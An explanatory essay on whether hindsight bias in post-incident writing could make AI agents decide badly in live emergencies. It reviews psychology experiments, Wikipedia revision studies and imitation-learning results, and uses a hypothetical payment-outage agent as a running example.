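# Does Training on Hindsight-Heavy Crisis Accounts Impair AI Agents in Live Emergencies?

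## What exactly is being claimed?

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable, or more inevitable, once one knows how it ended. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1970s. It bears on artificial intelligence because language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, learn from human writing, and people complete most accounts of wars, pandemics, accidents and outages after they know the outcome. Some people worry that a model trained on such accounts will absorb their after-the-fact certainty, and so act too confidently in a live emergency or expect it to end as some past crisis did.

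Nobody appears to have tested that worry as a whole. Experiments have tested parts of it, some with people and some with models, and they are easy to mistake for tests of the whole.

### A payment outage, seen twice

Suppose a company has an AI agent monitoring its online shop. Engineers release a new version of the software, and soon afterwards customers' payments begin to fail. The agent can restore the old version, or it can repair the database, where some payment records look damaged. It can also investigate further by reading more logs, retrying a failed payment on a test copy, or finding out whether the bank that processes the cards is having problems.

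Every option can do harm. If the release changed how the database stores payments, the old version may be unable to read the newer records, in which case undoing the release will make matters worse. Repairing healthy records can damage them. Payments also keep failing while the agent checks. A live emergency is a situation like this, in which someone must act before knowing the cause, the extent or the outcome.

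A week later, an engineer writes the incident report. Suppose she now knows that the release caused the fault and that undoing it worked. She opens with the cause, mentions the one alert that pointed to the release, and leaves out several that pointed elsewhere and turned out to be irrelevant. She does this in good faith, because her readers want to stop the fault from recurring and the dead ends would only slow them down. Her report is a retrospective account, a text by someone who already knew the outcome. The chat messages and logs from the hour itself are contemporaneous text, written while the bank, the database and the release were all still possible causes.

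A model trained on thousands of reports like hers gets many examples of releases that caused the problem and of prompt, successful reversals, but far fewer examples of the minutes when nobody could tell whether the release was at fault.

### How a model becomes an agent

A language model begins as a program with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, developers run passages of text through it and adjust the numbers so that the model gives a higher probability to whatever word, or piece of a word, comes next. The procedure is the same for a sentence written during a crisis and one written a year later.

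After the initial training, a model is trained further on instructions, worked tasks and feedback. Willison (2024), in *Claude's Character*, quotes Anthropic's description of this later training as the part that turns "a predictive text model into an AI assistant". Improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report. So any habit that a model picks up from crisis writing would have to survive a good deal of later training. Some inheritance from human text still seems likely. In *Claude's constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because of the human text in its training. But this is a developer's expectation about concepts, not a measurement of inherited bias.

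Even a fully trained model needs a scaffold to undo a release. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies it with data, tools, memory, instructions and limits. Anthropic uses "scaffold" and "harness" interchangeably for the system that processes inputs, manages the model's tool calls and returns results. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* separates the two words, but the distinction matters little for an outage. Osmani writes in *Agent Harness Engineering* that a raw model becomes an agent only once this software gives it state, tools, feedback and enforceable constraints. In the payment outage, the scaffold controls which logs reach the model and may block access to the database without a human's approval. An agent's haste or patience can therefore come from either the model or the scaffold.

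### The experiments that defined the two biases

Baruch Fischhoff ran the founding experiments on hindsight bias; a medical journal later reprinted his 1975 paper as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some of its facts favored the British and others favored the Gurkhas. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited them, and the British officers grew cautious only after some painful defeats. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the war ended, but each group was given a different ending, so three of them read a false one. All five groups then estimated, based on the passage, how probable each of the four endings had been.

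| Ending | Estimate by students told no ending | Estimate by students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true one) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff did the same with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, telling students an ending raised the probability they gave it, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It also changed how relevant they found the facts. One set of students rated the officers' late caution at 4.28 on a seven-point relevance scale when they knew no ending, 5.78 when they believed the British had won, and 4.11 when they believed the Gurkhas had. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." The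 engineer who keeps one alert and drops the rest is doing something similar to these students.

Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff told new groups to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, the average gap was still 9.2 points. When he asked others to guess the answers of students who did not know the outcome, the gap was 8.7 points.

The shift need not be a mistake, as Fischhoff himself grants. A judge who has seen four indistinguishable wars, two of them Gurkha victories, may properly raise the estimate above 50% on hearing of another Gurkha victory. In *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the field, Roese and Vohs (2012) argue that knowing how things ended is useful for present actions and future plans, but becomes a bias when people use it to judge what someone could have known at the time. This complicates the worry about AI, because an agent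 in the middle of an outage is choosing a present action, so using the endings of earlier outages seems, on its face, to be the useful kind of hindsight. The harm would have to come from accounts that make earlier outages look more predictable than they were to the people in them.

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's finding have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded, finding an effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. *Hindsight Bias*, by Seda and colleagues (2025), reports one of the failures. Their preregistered study of 431 Brazilians found no difference between judgments made with and without the ending, and pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of 0.12. Roese and Vohs count more than 800 papers on the bias, in fields from auditing to medical diagnosis, so it would be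 odd to conclude that it does not exist. But the original groups had about 20 students each, so 10.8 points is a rough estimate.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked participants to make a decision that depended on a probability estimate. Their 76 Stanford undergraduates listened to half an hour of testimony about a drawbridge in Duluth. Keeping an operator on duty through the winter would cost the city $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1,000,000 of damage, so hiring one made sense only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%. In the foresight version, a planning committee had yet to decide, and 6 of 25 participants (24%) voted to hire. In the hindsight version, the city had not hired an operator, the flood had happened, and a bakery was suing. There, 29 of 51 participants (57%) said the city should have hired the operator. About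 half of those 51 had also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine how events might have gone differently. The warning made almost no difference, as 56% of those who heard it found the city liable, compared with 58% of the others.

That failure is consistent with other research. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might. Instructing an AI agent to beware of hindsight may work better or worse than a judge's warning did, but the human results give little reason to rely on it.

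Kamin and Rachlinski also raise the possibility, which people tend to forget when they cite the study, that the foresight group may have been wrong because people underrate what has not happened yet. We can't tell from a gap between foresight and hindsight which of the two is mistaken.

Outcome bias is a different error, that of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision maker knew. To isolate it, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, fixed the probabilities in advance, so the outcome gave no information about the odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician went ahead. Twenty students rated the thinking behind such decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly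 correct). The same decision averaged 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

Readers might suspect that the physician knew something more, so Baron and Hershey also ran a version with money and a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. A man passes up a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his reasoning 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The result has also held up better than Fischhoff's. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the medical experiment with 692 people and found effects of roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. Outcomes affected the ratings even of participants who said outcomes should not count, with an effect of 0.64.

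Both biases can affect the engineer's report. Hindsight bias makes the release look like the obvious cause all along. Outcome bias makes the quick reversal look like good judgment, even if whoever ordered it skipped an easy check and got lucky.

### Four links

The worry about AI agents is a chain of four claims, and it needs all of them.

1. Hindsight shapes most of the writing about crises.
2. Training on that writing passes the distortion on to a model's behaviour.
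3. Later training and live information do not remove it.
4. What remains makes decisions in emergencies worse.

An argument that depends on a chain of claims is less likely to be right than it seems. If each of the four claims had an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true would be about 41%.

The claim about writing is the easiest to check. A researcher can compare text written during an event with later accounts of it, and count the rival explanations, expressions of doubt and false alarms that the later accounts omit. Wikipedia is a convenient source because it keeps every old version of its articles. The claim would fail if later accounts preserved the confusion, or if training data held so much text written during emergencies that the later accounts hardly mattered.

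A clean test of whether crisis writing changes behaviour would be to train two models that differ only in their share of retrospective crisis accounts, then test both on events neither has seen. Greater overconfidence in the model trained on more of these accounts would strongly support the claim, while finding no difference in a large enough test would count heavily against it. An easier experiment is to repeat Fischhoff's design on an already trained model by including the outcome in the question. That can show whether the model's answers shift as people's do, but not whether crisis writing caused the shift.

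Testing whether the distortion lasts requires measuring the agent before and after the later training, and with and without live logs and tools. If the gap closes once the agent can look things up, there is much less reason to worry. The concern remains if the agent has the logs but reads them selectively, in the way Fischhoff's students weighed the officers' caution. Later training could also add overconfidence of its own, which would then be wrongly attributed to crisis writing.

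Harm is the hardest to establish, because testing for it requires decisions that can do damage. Researchers would have to put agents through simulated outages in which the obvious cause is sometimes the wrong one, and add up the damage. They would also have to score the actual state of the system and ignore the agent's account of it. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight, which should be judged by whether the reservation exists in the database. It is also unclear what form any harm would take. Hindsight made Kamin and Rachlinski's participants favour more precaution, so a model trained on many stories of missed warnings might check too much instead of too little.

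### Memory, predictability and haste

People who discuss hindsight in AI often run together three effects that need different tests.

A model may have memorized how a particular event ended. If its training data covers an election, for example, it can "predict" the winner from recall. This ruins many experiments because recall passes for foresight, so researchers guard against it by choosing events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A new emergency has no ending to recall yet. At most, the remembered ending of a similar older case can bias the model's decision, which is outcome anchoring.

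A model may also treat events in general as more predictable than they are, including in a new emergency. Experiments on people suggest how this can happen. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) described scientific experiments to participants and found that those who learned the actual result thought it more likely to recur in a repeat than those who only imagined the same result. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records that Chen and colleagues found the same effect in 608 people, at 0.40 standard deviations. So knowing an outcome can make people overconfident about what comes next as well as about the past. Learning from other cases can also help. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* revisits work by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023), who found that people who learned the true values of some objects misremembered their earlier guesses about other objects of the same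 kind, but the same people also made better estimates for new ones.

The standard way to detect inflated predictability is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 90% likely, about nine in ten occur. The Brier score folds this into a single number. For N questions, with stated probability $p_i$ and result $o_i$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), it is

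$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

and lower is better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 when the event happens and 0.81 when it does not. If such events happen only six times in ten, her average is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50% every time. Saying 60% every time would make her perfectly calibrated and bring her to 0.24, yet it would never help anyone tell one case from another. A good score takes calibration and the ability to discriminate.

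People can be badly calibrated and never find out. Fischhoff describes a study in which, before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, people estimated how likely various events on the trips were. Too many of the events they had called nearly impossible happened. When later asked to recall their estimates, they remembered almost no such misses. If writers of retrospective accounts forget their surprises in the same way, their accounts will leave them out, and a model trained on those accounts cannot learn from them how often surprises occur.

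Finally, an agent may show premature commitment, which means settling on an explanation or an action before making a check that would have been worthwhile. Inflated predictability can lead to this, since a check looks like a waste of time to anyone who is already sure. There is some human evidence for this link. Roese and Vohs cite a horse-racing experiment in which participants nudged towards hindsight bias became more confident and readier to place similar bets again. But an agent can also be hasty for reasons unrelated to hindsight. If it undoes the release without looking into the bank, it may be following a pattern from a thousand tidy incident reports or an instruction in its scaffold to restore service whatever the consequences, and the logs would look the same either way.

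## Is writing about crises really shaped by hindsight?

Writing about disasters probably is shaped by hindsight, though there is less evidence for this than people's confidence in the claim suggests. For other kinds of events, the results conflict. Nearly all the studies measuring this use Wikipedia and come from an overlapping group of psychologists in Germany.

### Old versions of Wikipedia

Aileen Oeberst and four colleagues picked 33 events for which German Wikipedia had a relevant article beforehand. The events were elections, official decisions, personal decisions, disasters, sports results and scientific discoveries, with five or six of each. For every event, they retrieved three versions of the article: the last from before the event, the first to mention the outcome, and the one online eight weeks later. Ina von der Beck (2018), one of the five, reprints the study in her dissertation,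 *I knew it all along*.

Ten coders who did not know what the study was about rated how strongly each of the 99 versions pointed towards a particular event, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (highly). The ratings changed reliably between versions in only one of the six categories, disaster articles. There, the difference between versions accounted for 54% of the variation in ratings that remained after allowing for differences between articles (a partial eta-squared of .54). Disaster articles that editors had only just updated with news of the accident scored no higher than the versions from before it, and only the eight-week versions showed an increase.

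The sample includes only six disasters, and the p-values (.02 for the overall difference, .04 for before against eight weeks after) are not far below .05. The coders also read the pre-event version first and knew the outcome by the time they rated the later ones, so some of the slant could come from their own hindsight. But the same problem applied to elections and football, where no similar slant appeared.

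The slant came from the selection of facts, not their phrasing. Coders also counted sentences of the "it was not surprising that" type, and found about 0.7 per article before the event and 0.5 eight weeks after. The later English article on the Fukushima nuclear plant, which the group used in other experiments, covered the risks of that type of reactor. The earlier article did not mention those risks, though they had mostly been public knowledge before the 2011 accident.

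The group also analyzed the articles with word-counting software and got a different result. "Hindsight" words rose slightly across all categories, from 3.15% of the text before the event to 3.49% eight weeks after. This result deserves less weight than the coders' ratings because the count included tentative words such as "maybe" alongside words of cause and certainty, so an article could score higher by expressing more doubt.

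To check that the bias came from the writers, the researchers ran an experiment with an invented dam in the Pyrenees. All 176 participants received the same eleven newspaper clippings, some reassuring and some alarming, and some participants also learned that the dam had collapsed. They then had 35 to 40 minutes to write a Wikipedia-style article, alone or in groups of three. Raters scored how strongly the articles pointed to a disaster. Articles by people who knew of the collapse scored 2.49 out of 5, against 1.92 for the others, a difference of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. Writers who privately thought the collapse more likely also tended to write articles that pointed more strongly to a disaster. Working in a group made no difference, which suggests that having many authors may not cancel out each other's hindsight.

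### Why disasters and not elections?

The psychologists' explanation is causal model theory. People who learn of an event look for its causes and, like Fischhoff's students, give more weight to facts that fit the outcome they know. In their review, Roese and Vohs say that people end up focusing on one causal account and neglecting other reasonable ones. On this theory, a text becomes biased only when the writer knows the outcome, strongly wants to explain it, and has possible causes to draw on. That would explain the delay in the disaster articles, since editors knew about the accident immediately but had few explanations to add until later.

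Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2023), in *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work?*, tested this more directly. They examined 40 Wikipedia articles and ran three preregistered experiments in which a total of 720 people wrote or edited articles. Each experiment varied one possible influence on the bias. The size of the bias depended on how motivated the writers were to make sense of the event and on whether causal information was available. Wikipedia's content policies, which require neutrality and reliable sources, made no detectable difference. A writer can follow such rules and still pick only the facts that fit the outcome, since each of those facts is true and has a source.

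Their field study also found hindsight bias in articles about various kinds of events, so the earlier conclusion that only disasters are affected may be too narrow. *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* (Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues, 2019) reports contrary evidence from a single state election. Some participants gave their own judgments before and after the result, while others rated versions of the Wikipedia article from before and after it. The individuals showed hindsight bias and the article did not. A Bayesian analysis substantially supported the absence of bias in the article, which is stronger evidence than failing to detect bias. The researchers also controlled for the raters' own hindsight.

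A result from one election can't settle much about other elections or other kinds of events. But it does rule out the simple version of the worry, that anything written after the fact carries the writer's hindsight. A narrower version is better supported, and unfortunately it fits crises well, because after an explosion or a serious outage people badly want an explanation and investigators work hard to supply one.

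### Does the slant reach readers?

A slant that coders can detect might still be too weak to matter, so the group gave readers real articles. In one experiment, 135 people who had never heard of a 2009 accident at a Siberian hydroelectric plant read about the plant, then estimated how likely the accident had been compared with three alternatives. Those who learned of the accident during the experiment were told to ignore it.

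| What participants read | Likelihood of the accident | Inevitability (1–5) | Foreseeability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information about the plant | 17.5% | 2.36 | 1.96 |
| The same, plus a short notice of the accident and its cause | 18.5% | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| The Wikipedia article from eight weeks after the accident | 25.8% | 3.27 | 2.32 |

The short notice barely changed the likelihood estimates. The full article changed them more, but only the difference in inevitability between the last two groups was statistically clear.

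The Fukushima experiments used people who already knew about the disaster. Von der Beck and her colleagues asked 446 people, mostly from Germany, the United States, Vietnam and Sweden, to rate how likely the accident had been on a scale from 1 to 11. They then read the plant's English Wikipedia article, either the last version from before the accident or the one from eight weeks after it began, and rated the likelihood again. The average rating barely changed among readers of the earlier version (6.08 to 6.02) but rose from 6.31 to 7.23 among readers of the later one, leaving the two groups 0.4 standard deviations apart. The later version also made the disaster seem more foreseeable, though not more inevitable.

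In a follow-up with 144 people, the Vietnamese participants read Vietnamese translations. The later article again affected the Americans but had no detectable effect on the 85 Vietnamese participants. A reanalysis of the Vietnamese participants in the first experiment found no effect either. The researchers had expected the opposite and have no good explanation. An earlier study had found similar effects in Germans and in Vietnamese people living in Germany, so a simple cultural explanation doesn't work very well.

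These results show that the later articles change readers' judgments, but not that they mislead readers. Someone who learns that a reactor design had known weaknesses should think an accident more likely than someone who has read only about its output and construction. To show that the later articles distort judgment, researchers would need to compare them with articles that list everything known beforehand, including the reasons for expecting no accident, and none of these experiments did. The same ambiguity applies to AI training, since a model that rates accidents as more likely after training on accident reports may have learned something true.

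### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports and official inquiries would matter more than Wikipedia articles to an agent handling a payment outage, because they are closer to its work. No study on the scale of the Wikipedia research appears to have compared such reports with the logs of the same incidents. The case that hindsight distorts them rests mainly on safety researchers' arguments and individual investigations.

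Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied accidents, warned in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that hindsight bias hinders accident investigation. He also argued against attributing an accident to a single root cause, because serious failures in well-defended systems need several faults at once. Sidney Dekker, in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, compares an unfolding accident to a tunnel. The investigator stands outside and can see the exit and every hazard along the way, while the people inside saw only what was in front of them at each moment. Dekker warns investigators against picking out fragments of the record that form a pattern only in retrospect.

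In practice, reports often leave out theories that a team pursued for an hour and then abandoned, and alarms that sound every week without consequence, as well as irrelevant alerts like those the engineer in the payment example omitted.

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 is the best-known documented case. Rubber seals in one of its booster rockets failed on a cold morning, and the night before, engineers had argued against launching. Many readers of the presidential commission's findings came away thinking that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan thought so too at first, but after years of studying NASA's internal documents, she concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had largely followed their rules. Warnings about the seals had reached them mixed with reassuring results, in weak form,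 or so often that they had become routine. For example, some flights came back with damaged seals, but later ones came back without damage. The warnings looked unmistakable when people reviewed them together after the explosion.

Vaughan's interpretation has its critics, and some inquiries do keep the messy details. The commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant reported that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Accident investigators often publish transcripts of cockpit recordings. Google's published template for incident reports includes a timeline and a heading for places where the team got lucky. Writing about crises therefore tends to omit such details but does not always do so, and the strength of that tendency remains a matter of judgment.

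### Text written at the time

Even if hindsight slanted every later account, a model's training data also contains text produced before anyone knew how the crisis would end. News agencies file reports within minutes of an explosion, newspapers run live blogs, engineers ask for help on public forums while their servers are down, and transcripts from cockpits and control rooms end up online. If there is enough of this text, a model can learn from it what a crisis looks like while the outcome is still unknown.

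Training data certainly includes some writing produced before the outcome was known. The Pile, an open training corpus that Gao, Biderman and colleagues described in 2020, draws 0.88% of its text from logs of live chat channels where users of the Ubuntu operating system help each other with faults. Another 0.14% consists of emails from the energy company Enron, many of which employees wrote in the months before it collapsed. The English Wikipedia accounts for about 1.5%, but the corpus uses a snapshot of current articles, so it contains the later account of a disaster and leaves out the earlier versions in the page history.

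In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) estimated that 92% of the pages in C4, a widely used web corpus collected in 2019, dated from 2011 or later. They based this on when the Internet Archive had first saved a sample of the pages. But a document's date alone doesn't show whether its author knew how the crisis would end. A news story from March 2011 might describe Fukushima as it unfolded and Chernobyl in hindsight, even in the same paragraph. One would have to compare each document's date with the course of the event it describes.

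Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much of the crisis writing in training data is shaped by hindsight. The companies behind the leading models do not release their training data, so outsiders could measure this only in open corpora. The missing measurement is the largest gap in the first step of the argument, because that step claims that most crisis writing is shaped by hindsight.

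The share of crisis writing done in hindsight probably varies a great deal by type of crisis. A pandemic produces millions of news stories while it lasts. When a company's payment system fails, the messages engineers exchange during the outage usually stay inside the company, and the public sees only the tidy report written afterward, if it sees anything. The relevant writing may therefore be considerably more skewed toward hindsight for an agent that manages software than for one that answers questions about epidemics. This is an inference from who publishes what, not a count.

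Text from the time contains hindsight too. Days after Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014, von der Beck asked people how likely various explanations were. A hundred of them took part again a year later, when searchers had still not found the plane and no new information had emerged about what happened on board. By then, opinion had shifted from hijacking towards technical failure. She asked 58 of them to recall their original answers. On average, they had given technical failure a likelihood of 21% but remembered giving it 41%. Their recollections did not differ reliably from what the other participants currently believed.

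A laboratory version with a missing ferry produced the same pattern, and an unconfirmed theory about the cause distorted people's memories about as much as a confirmed answer did. An engineer who decides at half past two that the database is at fault may therefore write at three o'clock that it had looked suspicious from the start. This problem affects interviews and running summaries, but not logs and raw transcripts, because nobody writes those from memory.

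### Could anyone count it?

For the benchmark *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) had two trained annotators read 50 English news articles and mark passages likely to trigger any of nine biases in a reader, including hindsight bias. A third person settled the final labels. Hindsight triggers appeared in 11 of the 50 articles, in 19 passages altogether. The articles dealt with subjects such as COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine, so even news about continuing crises can make past developments look predictable. Because the sample is small, the true share of articles with hindsight triggers in the collection it came from could be anywhere from about one in eight to one in three. That collection was built for studying persuasion techniques, and ordinary news may differ.

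The annotators agreed more on whether an article contained hindsight bias than they did for any of the other eight biases (a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But they agreed less on which words conveyed hindsight bias than they did for any other bias. People seem to find it easier to recognize hindsight in a text than to pick out the words that convey it.

Counting hindsight bias across billions of documents would require a model, and the six that Fettach and De Bie tested would probably undercount it if used the same way. Even with ten annotated examples, they reported it in 7.5 articles on average, compared with 11 for the annotators. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in fewer than two. The models had only a one-line definition of each bias, while the annotators had a full codebook, so better instructions or newer models might close some of the gap.

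A more basic limitation, which better models would not fix, is that the benchmark covers only biases visible in the text, because annotators need a passage to highlight. In the Wikipedia studies, telltale phrases were rare, and the slant came from which facts the editors chose. If a writer leaves out an alarm, an annotator has nothing to highlight. To find the omission, someone would have to compare the report with the original logs, which companies seldom publish.

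## How could hindsight in training text lead to bad decisions?

Even if most incident reports leave out the responders' confusion, a model trained on them will not necessarily handle an outage badly. The omission could plausibly lead to bad decisions in three ways. The model may copy the actions of people who had more information than it has. It may learn from an unrepresentative sample of events. Or it may learn to write without the hesitations that make a person stop and think again. It matters which of these is at work, if any, because an agent that skips checks needs a different remedy from one that overestimates how often alarms are serious.

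The support for these mechanisms comes from mathematics and from experiments with games, simulated robots and maths problems. None of the experiments described here used incident reports.

### Copying someone who had more information

In imitation learning, developers train a program to copy a demonstrator's actions. The demonstrator often has "privileged information" that the learner will not have when it acts. For example, a robot may learn to navigate by copying software that computes the shortest route from a complete map. The imitation gap is the difference between the demonstrator's behaviour and the behaviour the learner can acquire by copying it without that information.

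Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, worked out what happens even if the copying goes perfectly. Let $S$ be the full situation and $f(S)$ the part of it that the learner sees. When the learner sees $o$, it ends up with the policy

$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(o)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(S)\mid f(S)=o\big]$$

which is the teacher's average behaviour over all the situations that look like $o$. Training rewards the learner for giving a high probability to whatever the teacher did. If two situations look identical to the learner but the teacher acts differently in them, the best the learner can do is match how often the teacher took each action. Weihs and colleagues call this policy averaging.

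Their Poisoned Doors example shows that an agent copying a teacher that never makes a mistake can do worse than if it opened no door at all. The agent faces four doors. The first has a reward of 1 but opens only with a fixed code, which the agent has to discover by trial and error. The other three open freely. One of them, chosen at random each round, has a reward of 2, and the other two have a reward of -2. The teacher is given the location of the 2, so it opens that door every time and never enters the code. The copier can't tell the three free doors apart and sees the teacher favour none of them, so it picks one at random, for an expected reward of $(2-2-2)/3=-2/3$. Entering the code would have earned it 1 every time.

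When Weihs and colleagues trained programs on this task, those trained only by imitation scored −0.59. Those trained only by trial and error scored 0, which is what an agent gets if it never finds the code. The researchers also designed a method that copies the teacher only where the learner can predict what the teacher will do and uses trial and error elsewhere, and programs trained this way scored 1.

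A puzzle in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the payment outage. An agent chooses between two doors, one hiding gold (a reward of 10) and the other a tiger (a penalty of 100). Listening at the doors first carries a penalty of 1 and, in the simplest version, reveals where the tiger is. The demonstrator already knows this, so it never listens, and its demonstrations leave out the action the learner needs most. An agent that copies the demonstrator opens a door at random and averages −45, while one that listens first gets 9 (ignoring the small discount for delay).

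The missing action can be as basic as looking around. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a game in which an agent collects five boxes from a room. The teacher has the boxes' coordinates, so it can collect them all without turning its camera. The student has only the camera's narrow view, so it needs to keep turning to find the boxes.

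### The payment outage in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, given everything the agent can see, the release is at fault with probability 0.6 and the database with probability 0.4. The right repair scores 10 and the wrong one −20. A check that identifies the cause subtracts 1. The training reports were written after the cause was found, so each report gives the right repair and leaves out the check.

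| What the agent does | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the reported repairs in proportion (60% release, 40% database) | 0.52 × 10 − 0.48 × 20 | −4.4 |
| Always undoes the release | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Checks first, then makes the right repair | 10 − 1 | 9 |

The copier is right 52% of the time, because its choice and the true cause are both the release in 36% of outages and both the database in 16%. It does worse than an agent that always blames the more likely cause. Mentioning the check in some reports helps only in proportion to the share that mention it. If 30% of them did, the copier would check in 30% of outages and average about −0.4.

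An agent that compared expected payoffs would almost always run this check. If it assigns probability $p$ to its diagnosis, acting at once has an expected payoff of $10p-20(1-p)=30p-20$. This exceeds 9, the payoff from checking first, only when $p$ is above about 97%.

The copier isn't overconfident about the cause, though, because its 60–40 split matches the true odds. Asked how likely the release was to be at fault, it could answer 60% and be perfectly calibrated. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove a general version of this for language models. A model that copies a better-informed teacher is at least as uncertain about the next word as the teacher was on average. They also show that updating the learner alone cannot remove the remaining error, because the learner lacks the information behind the teacher's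 choices.

If agents learn from reports in this way, we would therefore expect them to skip checks rather than hold overconfident beliefs. A test that only collected stated probabilities could miss this problem, even in an agent that was damaging databases.

The Alignment Forum post *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* describes the result as a kind of overconfidence. Choosing one action from the mixture amounts to guessing the hidden facts and then acting as if one had observed them. The two descriptions are compatible, since the copier is uncertain until it picks a repair and decisive afterward. The post adds that a model copying better-informed people will ask questions as rarely as they do, and that nothing warns the user when this happens. To detect it, a researcher would have to count the agent's checks and questions.

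### Does the gap appear outside puzzles?

Meher, He and colleagues (2026), in *Racing the Clock*, trained a model to steer a simulated robot using video and written instructions. The robot had to find as many objects of a given kind, such as chairs, as it could in a limited number of steps. One demonstrator had the location of every object, while another had to search, using what it had already discovered and general patterns about which objects rooms tend to contain.

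| | Demonstrator, 400 steps | Model trained on it, 400 steps | Demonstrator, 2,000 steps | Model trained on it, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given every location | 99.8% | 45.0% | 100% | 65.5% |
| Had to search | 91.6% | 58.0% | 98.0% | 72.7% |

The better demonstrator's student performed worse, as the theory predicts. But the demonstrators also differed in how they planned, one object by object and the other room by room, and Meher and colleagues do not attribute the reversal to information alone. Each student's score also has a margin of error of about seven points, so the gap at 2,000 steps is only suggestive.

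An experiment by Weihs and colleagues better isolates the effect of a teacher knowing more than its student, though in a much simpler setting. They varied how far the teacher and the student could see on a grid. Students did nearly as well as possible when both could see equally far, and much worse when the teacher could see even slightly farther. The largest gaps did not always lead to the worst performance.

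### Which alarms get a report?

Reports can also mislead even when every sentence in them is accurate and complete. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has 1,000 alarms in a year and 20 of them become major outages. Engineers write reports on 18 of those 20 and on 12 of the 980 harmless alarms. Of the alarms with a report, 60% were serious, compared with 2% of all alarms.

Engineers have good reason to write about the outages that did damage, so this can happen even if nobody is biased. But an agent that treated their reports as a representative sample would think a new alarm was 30 times as likely to be serious as it really is. Suppose that halting payments costs 5 and prevents a major outage that would cost 100. At the true rate of 2%, carrying on costs an average of 2 per alarm, so the company should not halt payments for an ordinary alarm. At the agent's estimate of 60%,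 carrying on seems to cost 60, so the agent halts payments every time. Over a year with 1,000 alarms, it spends 5,000 to prevent 2,000 worth of damage.

Selective reporting can give an agent false beliefs. An engineer who fixes an outage in four minutes by undoing a release may never write it up, while one who corrupts the payment records in the attempt will probably have to write a long report. An agent trained on those reports might overestimate the risk of undoing releases and be too reluctant to do it. In other cases, selective reporting can make an agent not cautious enough.

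The distortion is limited to factors that affect whether someone writes a report. In the example, nearly every major outage gets a report, so the reports would give a fair picture of what causes major outages and mislead only about how often an alarm turns into one. A reader who knows the reporting rates can correct the error. Engineers report 90% of major outages and about 1.2% of harmless alarms, so serious alarms are about 73 times overrepresented, and dividing the odds by 73 brings the 60% back to 2%. A model might learn to make a rough version of this correction from technical manuals and forum threads in which engineers complain about false alarms.

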